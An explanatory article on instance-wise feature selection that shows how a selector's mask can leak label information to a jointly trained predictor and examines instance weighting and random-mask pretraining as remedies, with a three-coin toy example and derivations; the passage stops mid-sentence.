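# Training feature selectors whose masks carry no hidden information: instance weighting, random-mask pretraining and their successors

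## How a selector's mask can give away the label

Instance-wise feature selection explains a machine-learning model's output one example at a time. For each input, it selects a few features that account for the label, such as words in a film review, pixels in an image or entries in a medical record. Ordinary feature selection produces one list of useful features for a whole dataset, whereas an instance-wise method can select different features for each input. This matters when, for example, the route to a diagnosis differs between patients.

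Many of these methods train two neural networks together, one to pick features and the other to predict the label from those features alone. *Why Attentions May Not Be Interpretable?* (Bai, Liang and colleagues, 2021) and *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) showed that the two networks can learn a code in which the choice of features stands for the label. The second network can then predict well from features that do not explain the label, so its accuracy does not show that the first network picked the features that matter. Later remedies mostly change how the second network learns, for instance by reweighting its training examples or by training it first on features picked at random.

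### Selector, predictor and mask

The selector is the network that picks features. It takes the whole input x and produces a mask m with one entry per feature, 1 if the feature is visible and 0 if it is hidden. Multiplying x and m entry by entry gives the masked input, x⊙m, in which every hidden feature is zero. (Some methods use a special blank token or the feature's average value instead of zero.) The predictor takes the masked input and returns a probability for each label. The labels can come from the world or from an existing model, and the method explains the data or that model accordingly.

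A hard mask contains only zeros and ones. A soft mask also allows values in between, so a feature can be 30% visible. Hard masks make clearer explanations but are awkward to train, because a jump from 0 to 1 has no usable gradient for passing the predictor's error back to the selector.

In joint training both networks minimise a single loss. For one example it is

loss = −log q(y | x⊙m) + λ · (number of visible features)

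where q is the probability that the predictor gives to the correct label y. The first term is the prediction loss. The second charges a price λ for each visible feature, without which the selector could simply leave everything visible. A fixed budget of k features can replace the price, and Jethani and colleagues treat the two as versions of the same constrained problem. Neither version contains a term that makes the *values* of the visible features do the predicting.

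Chen, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Explain*, introduced instance-wise feature selection under that name, along with a method called L2X. The user fixes k, the number of features to select. L2X then seeks the selector that maximises the mutual information between the selected features and the label, which is how much seeing those features reduces uncertainty about the label. Mutual information is intractable for realistic models, so L2X maximises a lower bound on it, the average log-probability that the predictor gives the label. During training, L2X uses soft masks. It draws k random vectors from a smoothed distribution (the Gumbel-softmax trick), keeps the largest of the k values for each feature, and multiplies the input by the result. After training, the mask is hard and consists of the k features with the highest scores. According to *Explaining by Removing* (2020), which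 puts many explanation methods into one framework, the information-theoretic interpretation of L2X holds only if the predictor matches the true probability of the label given the selected features, and joint training does not guarantee that.

*INVASE* (Yoon, Jordon and van der Schaar, 2019) removed the fixed budget. Its selector gives each feature its own probability of being visible and draws each independently, so one patient's explanation can contain two features and another's six. A penalty on the number of visible features keeps explanations short. The masks are hard even in training, so they provide no slope for the selector to learn from. INVASE instead uses the actor-critic method from reinforcement learning, with the predictor's success as the selector's reward. A third network, the baseline, predicts the label from the full input. Subtracting its score from the reward makes learning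 less noisy without changing the goal of the other two networks.

This family of methods is still in use. *Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026) presents a new member and lists both L2X and INVASE as methods that fail to avoid leakage. Leakage here means information about the label that reaches the predictor through the choice of features, beyond what their values provide.

The choice of features can carry a lot of information. INVASE gives the predictor the mask as a separate input, but a predictor that receives only x⊙m can usually recover the mask from the positions of the zeros. A 28 by 28 image has 784 pixels, so a selector limited to one pixel can produce 784 different masks, and only ten are needed to encode the ten digits. Jethani and colleagues proved more generally that if the input fully determines the label and there are at least as many features as classes, joint training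 with a penalty on the number of selected features has an optimum that shows the predictor at most one feature per example. In practice, L2X reached 96% accuracy on handwritten digits from a single pixel. When the input leaves the label uncertain, the mask can also encode the degree of uncertainty.

Passing the mask to the predictor is harmless in itself. Following INVASE, *Conformal Prediction Sets Quantify Information Gain* (2026) feeds its networks both the masked input and the mask, but it draws a new random mask for every training example, so the mask carries no information about the label. The mask can reveal the label when a selector chooses it based on the whole input.

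### Attention as a selector

Attention layers, a standard part of language models, fit the same scheme. An attention layer weights each item of its input and passes on the weighted values. Bai and colleagues write this as Mask(Q, K)⊙V, where V holds the values and the layer computes the weights from a query Q and keys K. The weights are a soft mask, and the part of the model after the layer acts as the predictor. Chen and colleagues note that L2X amounts to a hard attention model in one of their experiments, which uses whole sentences as features.

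People had long highlighted words by attention weight and read the result as an explanation, but in 2019 this practice came under dispute. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, found that attention weights agreed only weakly with other measures of a word's importance, and that very different weights often gave almost the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that the answer depends largely on whether one wants a plausible explanation or a faithful one, and that changing the weights separately for each example detaches them from the network that learned them. When they trained whole models to produce alternative weights, those weights mostly worked poorly as guides for a simpler model. Serrano and Smith, in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, deleted items at the attention layer, checked whether the model's decision changed,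 and judged attention a noisy predictor of importance and "by no means a fail-safe indicator". *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) still calls the question contested, and *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) describes a field that has moved from reading attention patterns towards intervening on them.

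Bai and colleagues asked why trained attention misses important words. They attribute it to leakage, which they call combinatorial shortcuts. In their extreme case, a classifier of positive and negative texts puts its attention on the first word of every positive text and the last word of every negative one, whatever the words are. The later layers can then predict the label from which end received the attention. Bai and colleagues argue that this can happen even in the many attention models that add the weighted values together, which discards their positions, because different positions in a text tend to hold different words and many models encode each word's position along with the word.

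### A trial without random assignment

Bai and colleagues use causal inference to explain how such a code arises. The predictor should learn E(Y|X⊙M), the expected label given a masked input, for any mask. The mask is like a treatment and the example is like a patient. If experimenters assign treatments at random, the outcomes give unbiased estimates of what each treatment does. Otherwise, the estimates can be badly wrong. In their example, uranium miners tend to be stronger than other people, so someone who reads in a survey that miners live as long as everyone else might conclude that uranium mining is harmless.

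In joint training, the selector chooses each mask based on the full input. The predictor is trained only on the pairs of input and mask that the selector produces, in which the mask is already correlated with the label. It therefore learns the expected label given both the masked input and the fact that this particular selector chose this mask. This is accurate for the training data but biased as an estimate of E(Y|X⊙M). Because training also adjusts the selector to suit the predictor, the selector drifts towards masks that score well under the biased estimates.

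### Three coins

We can check all this by hand in a toy game made up for illustration. We toss three fair coins, and the label is the majority face. The selector sees all three coins and may show one to the predictor, which has to name the majority. We write heads as +1, tails as −1 and a hidden coin as 0, so (0, −1, 0) means that the selector showed coin 2, which landed tails.

A selector leaks nothing if it always shows coin 1 or picks a coin at random. If the visible coin is heads, the majority is heads too unless both of the other coins came up tails, which happens one time in four. The best any predictor can do is guess the visible face, which is right 75% of the time. Seeing one coin removes only about 0.19 bits of the one bit of uncertainty about the majority.

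Now suppose the selector shows coin 1 when the majority is heads and coin 2 when it is tails. A predictor trained alongside it can score 100% by using only which coin is visible and ignoring the face. If the coins land tails, heads, heads, the selector shows coin 1, which is tails, and the predictor correctly answers "heads". The predictor is reading the mask, meaning it has learned which label each selection pattern stands for. If we replace it with a predictor that uses only the visible face, accuracy drops back to 75%, because coin 1 matches a heads majority three times in four and coin 2 matches a tails majority equally often.

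Another selector shows any coin that agrees with the majority, which is always possible because at least two of the three do. The honest predictor names the visible face and is right 100% of the time. The mask need not encode the label for this to work. If the selector always shows the lowest-numbered coin that agrees, it shows coin 1 three times in four and coin 2 otherwise, whether the majority is heads or tails, so the identity of the visible coin carries no information about the label. This is steering, in which a selector that has seen all the values shows the ones that lead even an honest predictor to the right answer.

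Later sections return to this game, because a training method can stop one of these leaks and leave the other alone.

Both leaks can arise without anyone designing them. Suppose a selector uses only coins 1 and 2 and, because of its starting weights, happens to reveal coin 1 in 60% of heads majorities and 40% of tails majorities, whatever the faces. A predictor trained on these masks will put the chance of a heads majority at 82% when the visible coin is coin 1 and it is heads, but at only 67% when it is coin 2 and it is heads. Now suppose the selector switches to revealing whichever of the two coins gives the lower loss. When the majority is heads and both coins are heads, it reveals coin 1. When the two coins differ, it reveals the one that matches the majority. It now reveals coin 1 in 75% of heads majorities, up from 60%, and every visible coin matches the label. One round of adjustment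 has turned a small imbalance into perfect accuracy, through the feedback that Bai and colleagues describe.

Steering picks a reasonable coin to show, since a coin that came up heads helped produce a heads majority and a tail did not, but it makes the score misleading. An accuracy of 100% suggests that one coin settles the label, which is never true. Ellinson and colleagues state the aim of the field as finding the smallest set of features that gives the same label probabilities as the full input. In the coin game that set is always two coins showing the majority face, because a matching pair fixes the label however the third coin lands. No such set exists with a budget of one, so the extra 25 points come from the selector's knowledge of the coins it kept hidden.

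The original definitions still allow steering, though. Bai and colleagues define the ideal mask for an example as the one that minimises the loss between E(Y|x⊙m) and the actual label y, given an unbiased estimate of that expectation. When the majority is heads, an unbiased predictor gives "heads" a probability of 75% after a visible head and 25% after a visible tail, so the loss is 0.42 bits if the mask shows a head and 2 bits if it shows a tail. The ideal mask therefore shows a head, which means the ideal selector steers. L2X has the same optimum. Chen and colleagues prove that the best selector picks the subset with the smallest expected value of log 1/P(Y|x_S), where x_S stands for the selected features and the expectation is conditional on the full input, which in the coin game determines the majority. A perfectly randomised trial would therefore correct the predictor and stop it from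 reading the mask, but the best selector would still steer.

### Features that choose other features

Control-flow features, which decide which other features determine the label, are especially easy to lose this way. Ellinson and colleagues call them switch features, and extend the term to features that determine the label directly by falling on one side of a threshold. In their example, a café's profit depends on sales of coffee and hot chocolate when the temperature is below 20°C, and on sales of coffee, iced coffee and iced tea when it is 20°C or above. Temperature therefore matters every day, but a selector penalized for each visible feature can reduce its penalty by hiding the temperature on all warm days, so that a hidden temperature indicates a warm day.

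The selector can often leave out more features. Jethani and colleagues consider labels that come from a decision tree in which each branch ends in its own distinct set of relevant features. The selector shows the current branch's set, which identifies the branch. They prove that when training penalizes the number of selected features, the preferred optimum of joint training omits the control-flow features, which determine the branch. Their example is troponin, a blood marker of heart injury. If a patient with chest pain has abnormal troponin, heart imaging is the relevant feature for predicting death. If troponin is normal, a chest X-ray may be relevant instead. A jointly trained selector could show the right scan for each patient but omit the troponin result that determined which scan was relevant.

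This leak is harder to spot than the first-word, last-word code because most of the explanation is sound. The visible features are relevant to the label, and only the feature that made them relevant is hidden.

### Post-hoc accuracy

An independent score is needed to tell whether a selector has found the important features or a way to score well without them. Chen and colleagues proposed post-hoc accuracy, which is how often the model being explained gives its original output when everything the selector did not pick is blanked out. For a classifier of film reviews, ten words picked by L2X reproduced the original output more than 90% of the time. People who saw only those ten words agreed with the model on 84.4% of 500 reviews. On images of the digits 3 and 8, four small patches out of 49 reproduced the original output 95.8% of the time. Bai and colleagues used the same measure, filling hidden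 pixels with average values.

Post-hoc accuracy is attractive because the model used for evaluation never trained with the selector, so it could not have learned a code. In the coin game, for example, suppose the model being explained adds up the three entries and outputs the sign. With one coin visible and zeros elsewhere, it outputs that coin's face. The selector that codes heads as coin 1 and tails as coin 2 then gets a post-hoc accuracy of 75%, no better than picking a coin at random, while the steering selector gets 100%.

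Jethani and colleagues raise a different objection. The model was trained on complete inputs, and a review with all but ten words blanked out resembles nothing in its training data, so its predictions for that review may mean little. ROAR, an earlier procedure that Hooker and colleagues published in 2019, deals with this by training a new model on the masked inputs. But the selector produces those masks, so the new model can also learn the code. In the coin game, the coding selector would score 100% under ROAR.

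## Instance weighting: making masks unrelated to labels during training

When a study lacks random assignment, statisticians can partly correct for this by counting some people more than others. If uranium miners tend to be strong, for example, each frail miner counts as more than one person, so that the miners resemble the rest of the population in strength. *Why is Attention Not So Interpretable?* (Bai, Liang and colleagues, 2020), an early version of their 2021 paper, proposed a similar correction for masks, called mask-neutral learning. It multiplies each training example's loss by an instance weight, which is large if the example's label is unusual for its mask and small otherwise. With these weights, the mask alone no longer predicts the label over the whole training set.

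Some of the same researchers had already used such weights on biased text datasets. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2019) studied paired questions from the website Quora in *Selection Bias Explorations and Debias Methods for Natural Language Sentence Matching Datasets*. Three counts of how the questions recur and pair up in the dataset were enough to tell duplicates from non-duplicates with 79.6% accuracy, without using their text. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2020) studied Wikipedia comments in *Demographics Should Not Be the Reason of Toxicity*. Raters had marked 9.6% of all the comments as toxic, but 57.4% of those containing the word "gay". A classifier trained on these comments can learn to treat the word itself as toxic.

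For that word alone, the remedy is to weight each toxic comment containing it by 0.096/0.574, about 0.17, and each harmless one by 0.904/0.426, about 2.1. Toxic comments then make up 9.6% of the total weight of comments with the word, the same as their share of comments in general. Mask-neutral learning applies the same weighting to masks instead of words.

### The mask-neutral distribution

Imagine a large pool of examples, each with an input x, a label y and a mask m, in which masks and labels are statistically independent. Bai and colleagues call this the mask-neutral distribution, Q. A yes-or-no variable S determines which examples leave the pool and reach the predictor. The predictor therefore trains on a different distribution, P, which contains only the examples with S = 1:

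P(x, y, m) = Q(x, y, m | S = 1)

No program carries out this sampling. The selector simply produces masks, and the pool is a way of describing the result so that the mathematics of biased samples applies to it. The description rests on three assumptions:

- Q(y | m) = Q(y). In the pool, the mask carries no information about the label.
- Q(S=1 | x, y, m) = Q(S=1 | y, m) > 0. An example's chance of reaching the predictor depends only on its label and mask, and every combination of label and mask has some chance.
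- P(m) = Q(m) and P(y) = Q(y). Selection changes which masks go with which labels, but not how common each mask or each label is.

A randomised trial would go further and make the mask independent of the input as well as the label. Bai and colleagues acknowledge this, but consider independence from the input intractable when the mask and the input are both long vectors. Even if it were tractable, weighting could not achieve it for a selector that always gives the same input the same mask. The weight would have to be P(m)/P(m|x), and no weight can supply the input-mask pairs that the selector never produces. Independence from the label alone is easier to achieve, because a different input with the same label may have received the missing mask.

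The assumption about unchanged frequencies matters least. Zhang and colleagues (2020) show what happens without this assumption when the biased feature is part of the input. Applied to masks, their argument implies that the weight gains an extra factor, P(m)/Q(m), which is the same for every label that occurs with a given mask. A predictor that receives the mask as input only has to compare labels within that mask, so the factor cancels.

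### Deriving the weight

The weight for an example with label y and mask m is

w = P(y) / P(y|m)

or the label's overall frequency divided by its frequency among examples with that mask. To see why this works, start with the denominator. By the definition of P and Bayes' rule,

P(y|m) = Q(y | m, S=1) = Q(S=1 | y, m) · Q(y|m) / Q(S=1 | m)

Independence in the pool lets us replace Q(y|m) with Q(y), which equals P(y). Since selection leaves the frequency of each mask unchanged, Q(S=1|m) is the same for all masks and equals Q(S=1). Substituting both and rearranging gives

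w = Q(S=1) / Q(S=1 | y, m)

An example thus gets a weight of 5 if its combination of label and mask was five times less likely than average to reach the predictor. Selection depends on x only through y and m, so the denominator also equals Q(S=1 | x, y, m). A second use of Bayes' rule then gives

w = Q(x, y, m) / P(x, y, m)

The proof ends with a cancellation. For any loss L, averaging over the training distribution gives

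Σ P(x, y, m) · w · L = Σ Q(x, y, m) · L

For any predictor and loss function, the weighted loss on the data the selector produced equals the ordinary loss on the pool, where masks carry no information about labels.

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations*, use the same weight to stop image classifiers from relying on backgrounds, and derive it in one line without the variable S. With the mask in place of the background, their identity reads

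P(y) · P(m) · P(x | y, m) = [P(y) / P(y|m)] · P(x, y, m)

The left side describes data made by drawing labels and masks separately, then drawing an input to fit each pair. The method is limited because weighting changes how often each label occurs with each mask but leaves P(x | y, m) as the selector made it. For example, in positive reviews where the third word is visible, the third words are still the ones that led the selector to reveal them.

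By Bayes' rule, the weight also equals P(m)/P(m|y). This is closer to the form used in medical statistics, where researchers divide by a patient's probability of receiving the treatment. The version with P(y|m) is much easier to estimate because there are far fewer labels than masks. In one of Bai and colleagues' image tests, the selector shows 25 of 784 pixels, so there are about 10^47 possible masks but only two labels.

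### A mask that goes with one label 90% of the time

Suppose a training set has 50 positive and 50 negative reviews, and the selector shows either the first word or the last. It shows the first word for 45 of the positive reviews and 5 of the negative ones, and the last word for the others. A predictor can then classify 90% of the reviews correctly using only the position of the visible word.

Each label has a frequency of 0.5. A positive review with its first word visible gets a weight of 0.5/0.9, or 0.556, and a negative one gets 0.5/0.1, or 5. The 45 positive reviews now have a total weight of 25, and so do the 5 negative ones. The weights also balance the reviews whose last word is visible, so the position of the visible word no longer predicts the label.

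Weighting also makes training noisier, because ten of the 100 reviews now carry half of the total weight. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted examples that would give an equally precise average. It equals the square of the sum of the weights, divided by the sum of their squares. Here it is 36, so weighting reduces precision as much as discarding 64 of the reviews would. With two equally common labels and two equally common masks, the effective sample size is 4p(1−p) times the number of examples, where p is the fraction of the time that a mask goes with its usual label.

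| How often a mask goes with its usual label | Weight of a usual example | Weight of an exception | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.83 | 1.25 | 96% |
| 75% | 0.67 | 2 | 75% |
| 90% | 0.56 | 5 | 36% |
| 99% | 0.51 | 50 | 4% |
| 99.9% | 0.50 | 500 | 0.4% |
| 100% | 0.50 | no exceptions | 100% |

The effective sample size falls further when there are more labels. Bai and colleagues concentrate on two labels but note that the method extends to more. Suppose there are ten equally common labels, each paired with its own mask 90% of the time and with the other nine masks equally often in the remaining 10%. The usual pairings then get a weight of 0.11 and the exceptions a weight of 9, and the effective sample size is about 12% of the actual one.

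In the bottom row of the table, the mask perfectly encodes the label. Every example gets a weight of 0.5, and multiplying every loss by the same constant leaves the best predictor unchanged. Weighting can't correct the problem because the training data contain no positive review with a negative review's mask. The proof assumes that every combination of label and mask has a nonzero probability, so it doesn't apply here.

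Under a perfect code with two balanced labels, every weight is 0.5. Effective sample size does not reveal the problem, because it returns to 100% when all weights are equal. The average weight is a better check, since it should be 1, as setting L = 1 in the proof shows. Zhang and colleagues' 2019 procedure normalises the average weight, which would hide the difference.

Training can run into the same trouble before the code is perfect. If masks match labels 99.9% of the time, nine out of ten batches of 100 examples contain no exceptions, so corrections are rare and very large. Weighting is therefore most likely to work if it acts early, while exceptions are still common. Bai and colleagues made this harder in their tests by giving the selector the output of the model it was explaining. They note that this makes leakage more prominent, and it also makes a perfect code easy to learn.

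There is some evidence that the weights help when the correlation is 90%. Puli and colleagues coloured images of the digits 0 and 1 so that 90% of red images had one label and 90% of green images had the other, then reversed the pattern in the test set. The digit itself matched the label only 75% of the time. An ordinary classifier relied on colour and got 10% on the test set, whereas their reweighting method got 75%, the most any classifier can reach without using colour. With the same 90% correlation between bird type and background, reweighting raised accuracy on the reversed test set from 66% to 83%. On chest X-rays from two collections, it raised accuracy from 37% to 61%. These gains can't be credited to the weights alone, because the method also penalises the classifier's internal representation for revealing the nuisance, such as colour or background. The colours and backgrounds also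 stayed fixed throughout training, whereas a selector's masks change.

### Estimating the weights while the selector changes

The label frequencies P(y) come straight from the training data. For P(y|m), Bai and colleagues train a second classifier, which predicts the label from the mask, and alternate between training it and training the rest of the model. A round of training looks like this:

1. The selector produces a mask for each example.
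2. The mask classifier, which sees m but none of the input's values, learns to predict y.
3. Each example gets the weight P(y) divided by the probability that the mask classifier gives to the correct label.
4. The selector and predictor train on the weighted loss.

Bai and colleagues do not specify an architecture for the mask classifier or how often to switch between the two kinds of training. They warn that the method depends on an accurate estimate of P(y|m), which may take careful tuning because the true value changes as the selector learns.

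For two balanced labels, the odds that remain after weighting are the true odds divided by the estimated odds. Suppose that a mask goes with positive reviews 99% of the time, but the classifier estimates 90%. The true odds are 99 to 1 and the estimated odds are 9 to 1, which leaves odds of 11 to 1, so the mask still goes with positive reviews 92% of the time. If the truth is 90% and the estimate is 99%, the remaining odds are 1 to 11, and the mask now points to negative reviews.

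An accurate estimate can also quickly go out of date. In the coin game, a single adjustment raised the proportion of heads majorities in which the selector showed coin 1 from 60% to 75%. With weights based on the old figure, the majority would be heads in 67% of the weighted cases where coin 1 is visible. Correct weights would bring this down to 50%.

A mask classifier can also overfit. One of Bai and colleagues' image datasets has 11,982 training examples and 10^47 possible masks, so nearly every example could have its own mask. A flexible classifier could memorise which label went with each mask and give every correct label a probability close to 1. All the weights would then be close to 0.5, as they would be if the masks encoded the labels perfectly, even if the masks contained no usable information about the labels.

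Zhang et al. and Puli et al. both guard against memorisation with cross-fitting. They split the data into parts and estimate the probabilities for each part with a classifier trained on the others. In their 2020 work on toxic comments, Zhang et al. did this once, with random forests, before training the main model. They then compared false-positive rates on template sentences that differed only in the group they mentioned. On a set of 1.8 million comments, the summed differences between each group's rate and the overall rate fell from 3.088 to 0.085. The chance that the model ranked a toxic comment above a harmless one on the original test set fell only slightly, from 92.8% to 92.2%. On the Wikipedia comments, the summed differences fell less, from 7.413 to 4.798.

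One round of cross-fitting was enough for the comments because their words never change. A selector changes its masks throughout training, so the mask classifiers would need constant refitting. The selector also learns from the loss that the weights are meant to correct, so it can learn to exploit any leak that a poor estimate fails to correct.

### Whether a deep network responds to the weights

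Even correct weights may have little effect on a large predictor. *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (Byrd and Lipton, 2018) found that weighting changes a deep network's predictions early in training, but that the effect fades with further training if the network can separate the training classes. This is roughly because a weight multiplies a loss, and the losses shrink towards zero. Once a network gives the correct label a probability of 99.9%, the loss is about 0.001, and a weight of five raises it only to about 0.005. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) later explained the effect formally, based on the kind of solution that gradient descent tends to find.

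*Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) reports that, on a standard set of small photographs, weights again affected a deep network's predictions early in training. They had an obvious effect when combined with L2 regularisation, which penalises large parameters, but not with dropout, which switches off random units during training. Byrd and Lipton had found the same contrast but were uneasy about relying on it, because practitioners have no way to know how much L2 regularisation produces the correct amount of weighting.

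This matters for masks because weighting relies on the exceptions to stop the predictor from using the code. A large predictor can memorise the few exceptions from their visible words and keep using the code for everything else. It would then fit every training example, and the large weights on the exceptions would no longer change it. This may be part of why Bai and colleagues found weighting more stable with simple predictors, which have less capacity to memorise.

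They also suggest that dropout and batch normalisation, a layer that rescales activations using statistics of the current batch, may be unsuitable because both behave differently in training and testing, and the method needs well-calibrated probabilities. However, Byrd and Lipton found that batch normalisation restores some of the weights' effect, so it could also help. A small predictor with L2 regularisation fits both sets of findings.

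### Masks depend on the whole input

The proof's weakest assumption is that x affects selection only through the label and the mask. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that x may have a further influence during training. This seems hard to avoid, because the selector computes each mask from x. For example, two positive reviews get different masks because they contain different words. Bai and colleagues claim only that weighting can partially mitigate leakage.

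Instance weighting does not remove the information in the steering selector's choice of coin. In the coin game, this selector reveals a coin that agrees with the majority, choosing at random if more than one does. By symmetry, it shows each coin a third of the time, whether the majority is heads or tails. The mask and the label are therefore independent, so every weight is 1 and weighted training is the same as ordinary training. But the choice of coin is informative once we know how that coin landed. When coin 1 is heads, the majority is heads 75% of the time. That probability rises to 100% if the selector shows coin 1 and falls to 62.5% if it shows another coin.

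*Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage for Interpretable Machine Learning Predictions* (2024) defines label leakage in a way that covers this case. A selector has no label leakage if the probability of the label given the visible values stays the same when we also learn that the selector chose to show them. The steering selector has label leakage because learning this raises the probability from 75% to 100%.

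Not every stricter-looking measure catches it. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) separates the information in a masked input x′ about a class C into three terms:

I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

The first term on the right is the information in the visible values, the second is the information in the mask alone, and the third corrects for what the mask adds once x′ is known. If a reserved value such as zero marks the hidden features, x′ already reveals the mask and the third term is zero. To address this, Ellinson and colleagues fill hidden features with random values instead of a fixed one. Mask-neutral learning aims to make the second term zero. In steering, that term is already zero, so the formula attributes the whole bit of information about the majority to the visible coin, which provides only 0.19 bits by itself.

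Puli and colleagues also recognise that independence between label and nuisance is not enough. A feature can mix the two, for instance if it equals the label minus the nuisance plus some noise, and knowing the nuisance then makes it possible to predict the label more accurately from that feature. They add a penalty that pushes the label and the network's internal representation to be jointly independent of the nuisance. This penalty would also miss the steering selector, if we treat the choice of coin as the nuisance and the visible face as the representation. The visible face equals the label whichever coin is visible, so the penalty is zero. Weighting similarly misses a mask that reveals a hidden control-flow feature, if that feature does not predict the label by itself.

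Weighting prevents the drift into a code seen earlier in the coin game. There, the selector showed coin 1 in 60% of heads majorities and coin 2 in 60% of tails majorities, so the predictor came to treat a head on coin 1 as stronger evidence of a heads majority than a head on coin 2. With weights of 0.83 for the common pairings of coin and majority and 1.25 for the rarer ones, the predictor correctly puts the chance of a heads majority at 75% after a head on either coin. The assumptions all hold in this round because the faces affect the choice of coin only through the label.

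The selector then adjusts to the corrected predictor. When both coins match the majority, revealing either gives the same loss, so suppose the selector picks one at random. When they differ, it lowers the loss by revealing the one that matches. It now reveals coin 1 in half of the heads majorities and half of the tails majorities, so every weight is 1. But every visible coin agrees with the label, so the predictor learns to give a heads majority a probability of 100% when it sees a head, replacing the correct estimate of 75% after only one round.

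## Random-mask pretraining: training the predictor before the selector

In the coin game, one round of selector training undid what the weights had achieved, because the predictor went on learning from the coins that the selector showed. The other remedy that Bai and colleagues propose ends the predictor's training before the selector's begins. They call it random attention pretraining, and it has three steps:

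1. Draw a mask at random for each training example, regardless of its input and label, and train the predictor on the masked inputs.
2. Freeze the predictor, so that its parameters never change again.
3. Replace the random masks with a trainable selector or attention layer, and train only that.

In the third step, the error still passes back through the frozen predictor to the selector, so the selector learns which masks lower the loss. The method needs no instance weights and no mask classifier. In the coin game, the predictor learns in the first step that a visible head means a heads majority 75% of the time, whichever coin is visible. That estimate stays at 75% whatever the selector does later.

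### Why random masks give an unbiased estimate

Nobody can train a predictor on every combination of input and mask, so Bai and colleagues rely on random assignment, as in a medical trial. Write x_S for the values that mask m leaves visible. For any way of choosing masks, Bayes' rule gives

P(y | x_S, m) = P(y | x_S) · P(m | x_S, y) / P(m | x_S)

The left side is what a predictor learns if it can see which features are hidden and has enough data and capacity. The first factor on the right is what it should learn, the probability of the label given the visible values alone. The remaining ratio is the leak, which compares the probability of the mask given this label and these visible values to its probability given the visible values alone. If the masks are random, both probabilities equal P(m) and the ratio is 1.

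Instance weighting makes P(m | y)/P(m) equal to 1. This is the full ratio without the visible values, so instance weighting misses the steering selector, for which the full ratio is 4/3 when coin 1 is visible and heads, and the majority is heads.

Because P(m) cancels, the ideal predictor is the same for every distribution of random masks that gives each mask a nonzero probability. Research on Shapley values, which score a feature by its average contribution across subsets of the other features, uses this result. *FastSHAP* (2021) trains a "surrogate" predictor on randomly masked inputs to reproduce the output of the model being explained. The optimal surrogate gives that model's average output over the likely values of the hidden features, whatever the distribution of masks. *FW-Shapley* (2025) uses the same point to justify drawing masks uniformly.

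The cancellation fails if a hidden feature looks the same as a real value. For example, suppose an image has one pixel, which is black (0) or white (1) with equal probability, and the label is its colour. If training shows the pixel with probability q and replaces it with 0 otherwise, the pixel is black with probability 1/(2 − q) when the input is 0. That is 67% when q is one half and 51% when q is 25/784, but the correct probability is 100% for a visible black pixel and 50% for a hidden one. Images of digits are mostly black, so this ambiguity affects most pixels when a predictor receives only x⊙m. FastSHAP avoids it by marking hidden features with a value that never occurs in the data. A neural network proposed in *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) instead receives the mask as an extra input.

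Each image also needs a new random mask every time it is used in training. If it kept the same mask throughout, a large predictor could memorise which mask went with which label.

### What freezing prevents

The selector that signals a heads majority by showing coin 1 and a tails majority by showing coin 2 has an average loss of 0.81 bits against the frozen predictor. Always showing coin 1 gives the same loss, so the code does nothing to reduce it. Showing a coin that agrees with the majority lowers the loss to 0.42 bits, and training moves the selector towards doing that.

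The predictor trains only on masks unrelated to the label, so it does not learn to infer the label from the mask, and freezing its parameters prevents it from learning to do so while the selector trains. The selector can still steer the frozen predictor, because it receives the whole input and can lower the loss by revealing the values that push the predictor's estimates towards the right label.

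Freezing the predictor also removes the incentive to hide control-flow features. In the café example, random masks sometimes hide the temperature on cold days too while showing the sales of coffee, iced coffee and iced tea. A hidden temperature therefore no longer indicates a warm day, and the predictor has to average over warm and cold days. Showing the temperature then lowers the prediction loss, and the selector will show it if the loss falls by more than the penalty λ for one more feature.

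The predictor can also be trained alongside the selector. Jethani and colleagues do this, updating the predictor on random masks and never on the selector's, and report that training the predictor first performs similarly.

An earlier method randomised only part of the mask. *Information-Bottleneck Approach to Salient Region Discovery* (2019) describes a test on images of the digits 0 to 4, each with four solid rectangles added that contained no information about the digit. The selector and classifier, trained together, reached about 99% accuracy even though the masks showed the rectangles and often avoided the digit altogether. When the researchers revealed an extra random patch of each image, the classifier's accuracy fell to about 33% for some digits. Fine-tuning the classifier on these altered masks raised the lowest per-digit accuracy to 70.3%. When the researchers added a random patch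 throughout joint training, the selector mostly showed pixels from the digits.

The random patch makes a code less reliable, but the selector still produces the rest of the mask and the classifier still learns from it, so a code that survives the noise is mathematically possible. Training the predictor on fully random masks and then freezing it prevents it from learning a code.

Fine-tuning the frozen predictor on the selector's masks would prepare it for the masks it will have to handle, but it would also bring back joint training with all its leaks, because a selector that explains a finished prediction has access to the whole input. Such fine-tuning is safe in dynamic feature selection, where a system acquires features one at a time for each case, such as a series of medical tests. *Hypernetworks for Dynamic Feature Selection* (Fumanal-Idocin, Fernandez-Peralta and Andreu-Perez, 2026)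 describes the usual routine there as training a shared predictor on uniformly random subsets and then on the subsets that the selector picks. The selector's choices add no information because they depend only on the features already acquired, which the predictor also receives.

### Too many masks to cover

An unbiased estimate can still be poor if the random masks rarely resemble the selector's. An image with 784 pixels has 2^784 possible masks, or about 10^236. The simplest random mask shows each pixel with probability one half, so it shows 392 on average. In Bai and colleagues' test on the digits 3 and 8, the selector may show only 25, and a random mask would show exactly that many about once in 10^189 draws. The predictor would learn from digits with about half their pixels visible, which are easy to recognise, and then have to classify digits with only 3% visible.

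Small problems don't have this difficulty. Jethani and colleagues' synthetic datasets have 11 features and therefore 2,048 possible masks. With 10,000 training examples, each mask comes up about five times per pass through the data, and they trained for 1,000 passes.

For images, a lot depends on how the random masks are drawn. Bai and colleagues do not specify this. They write that they generate masks "completely at random", and their appendix describes the networks and the scoring without naming a distribution. Their definitions allow masks to be limited to a fixed number of features, which suggests random masks of 25 pixels, but their remark that pretraining must explore all possible masks evenly would also fit the half-visible kind. Anyone repeating the experiment has to choose, and the options are far apart:

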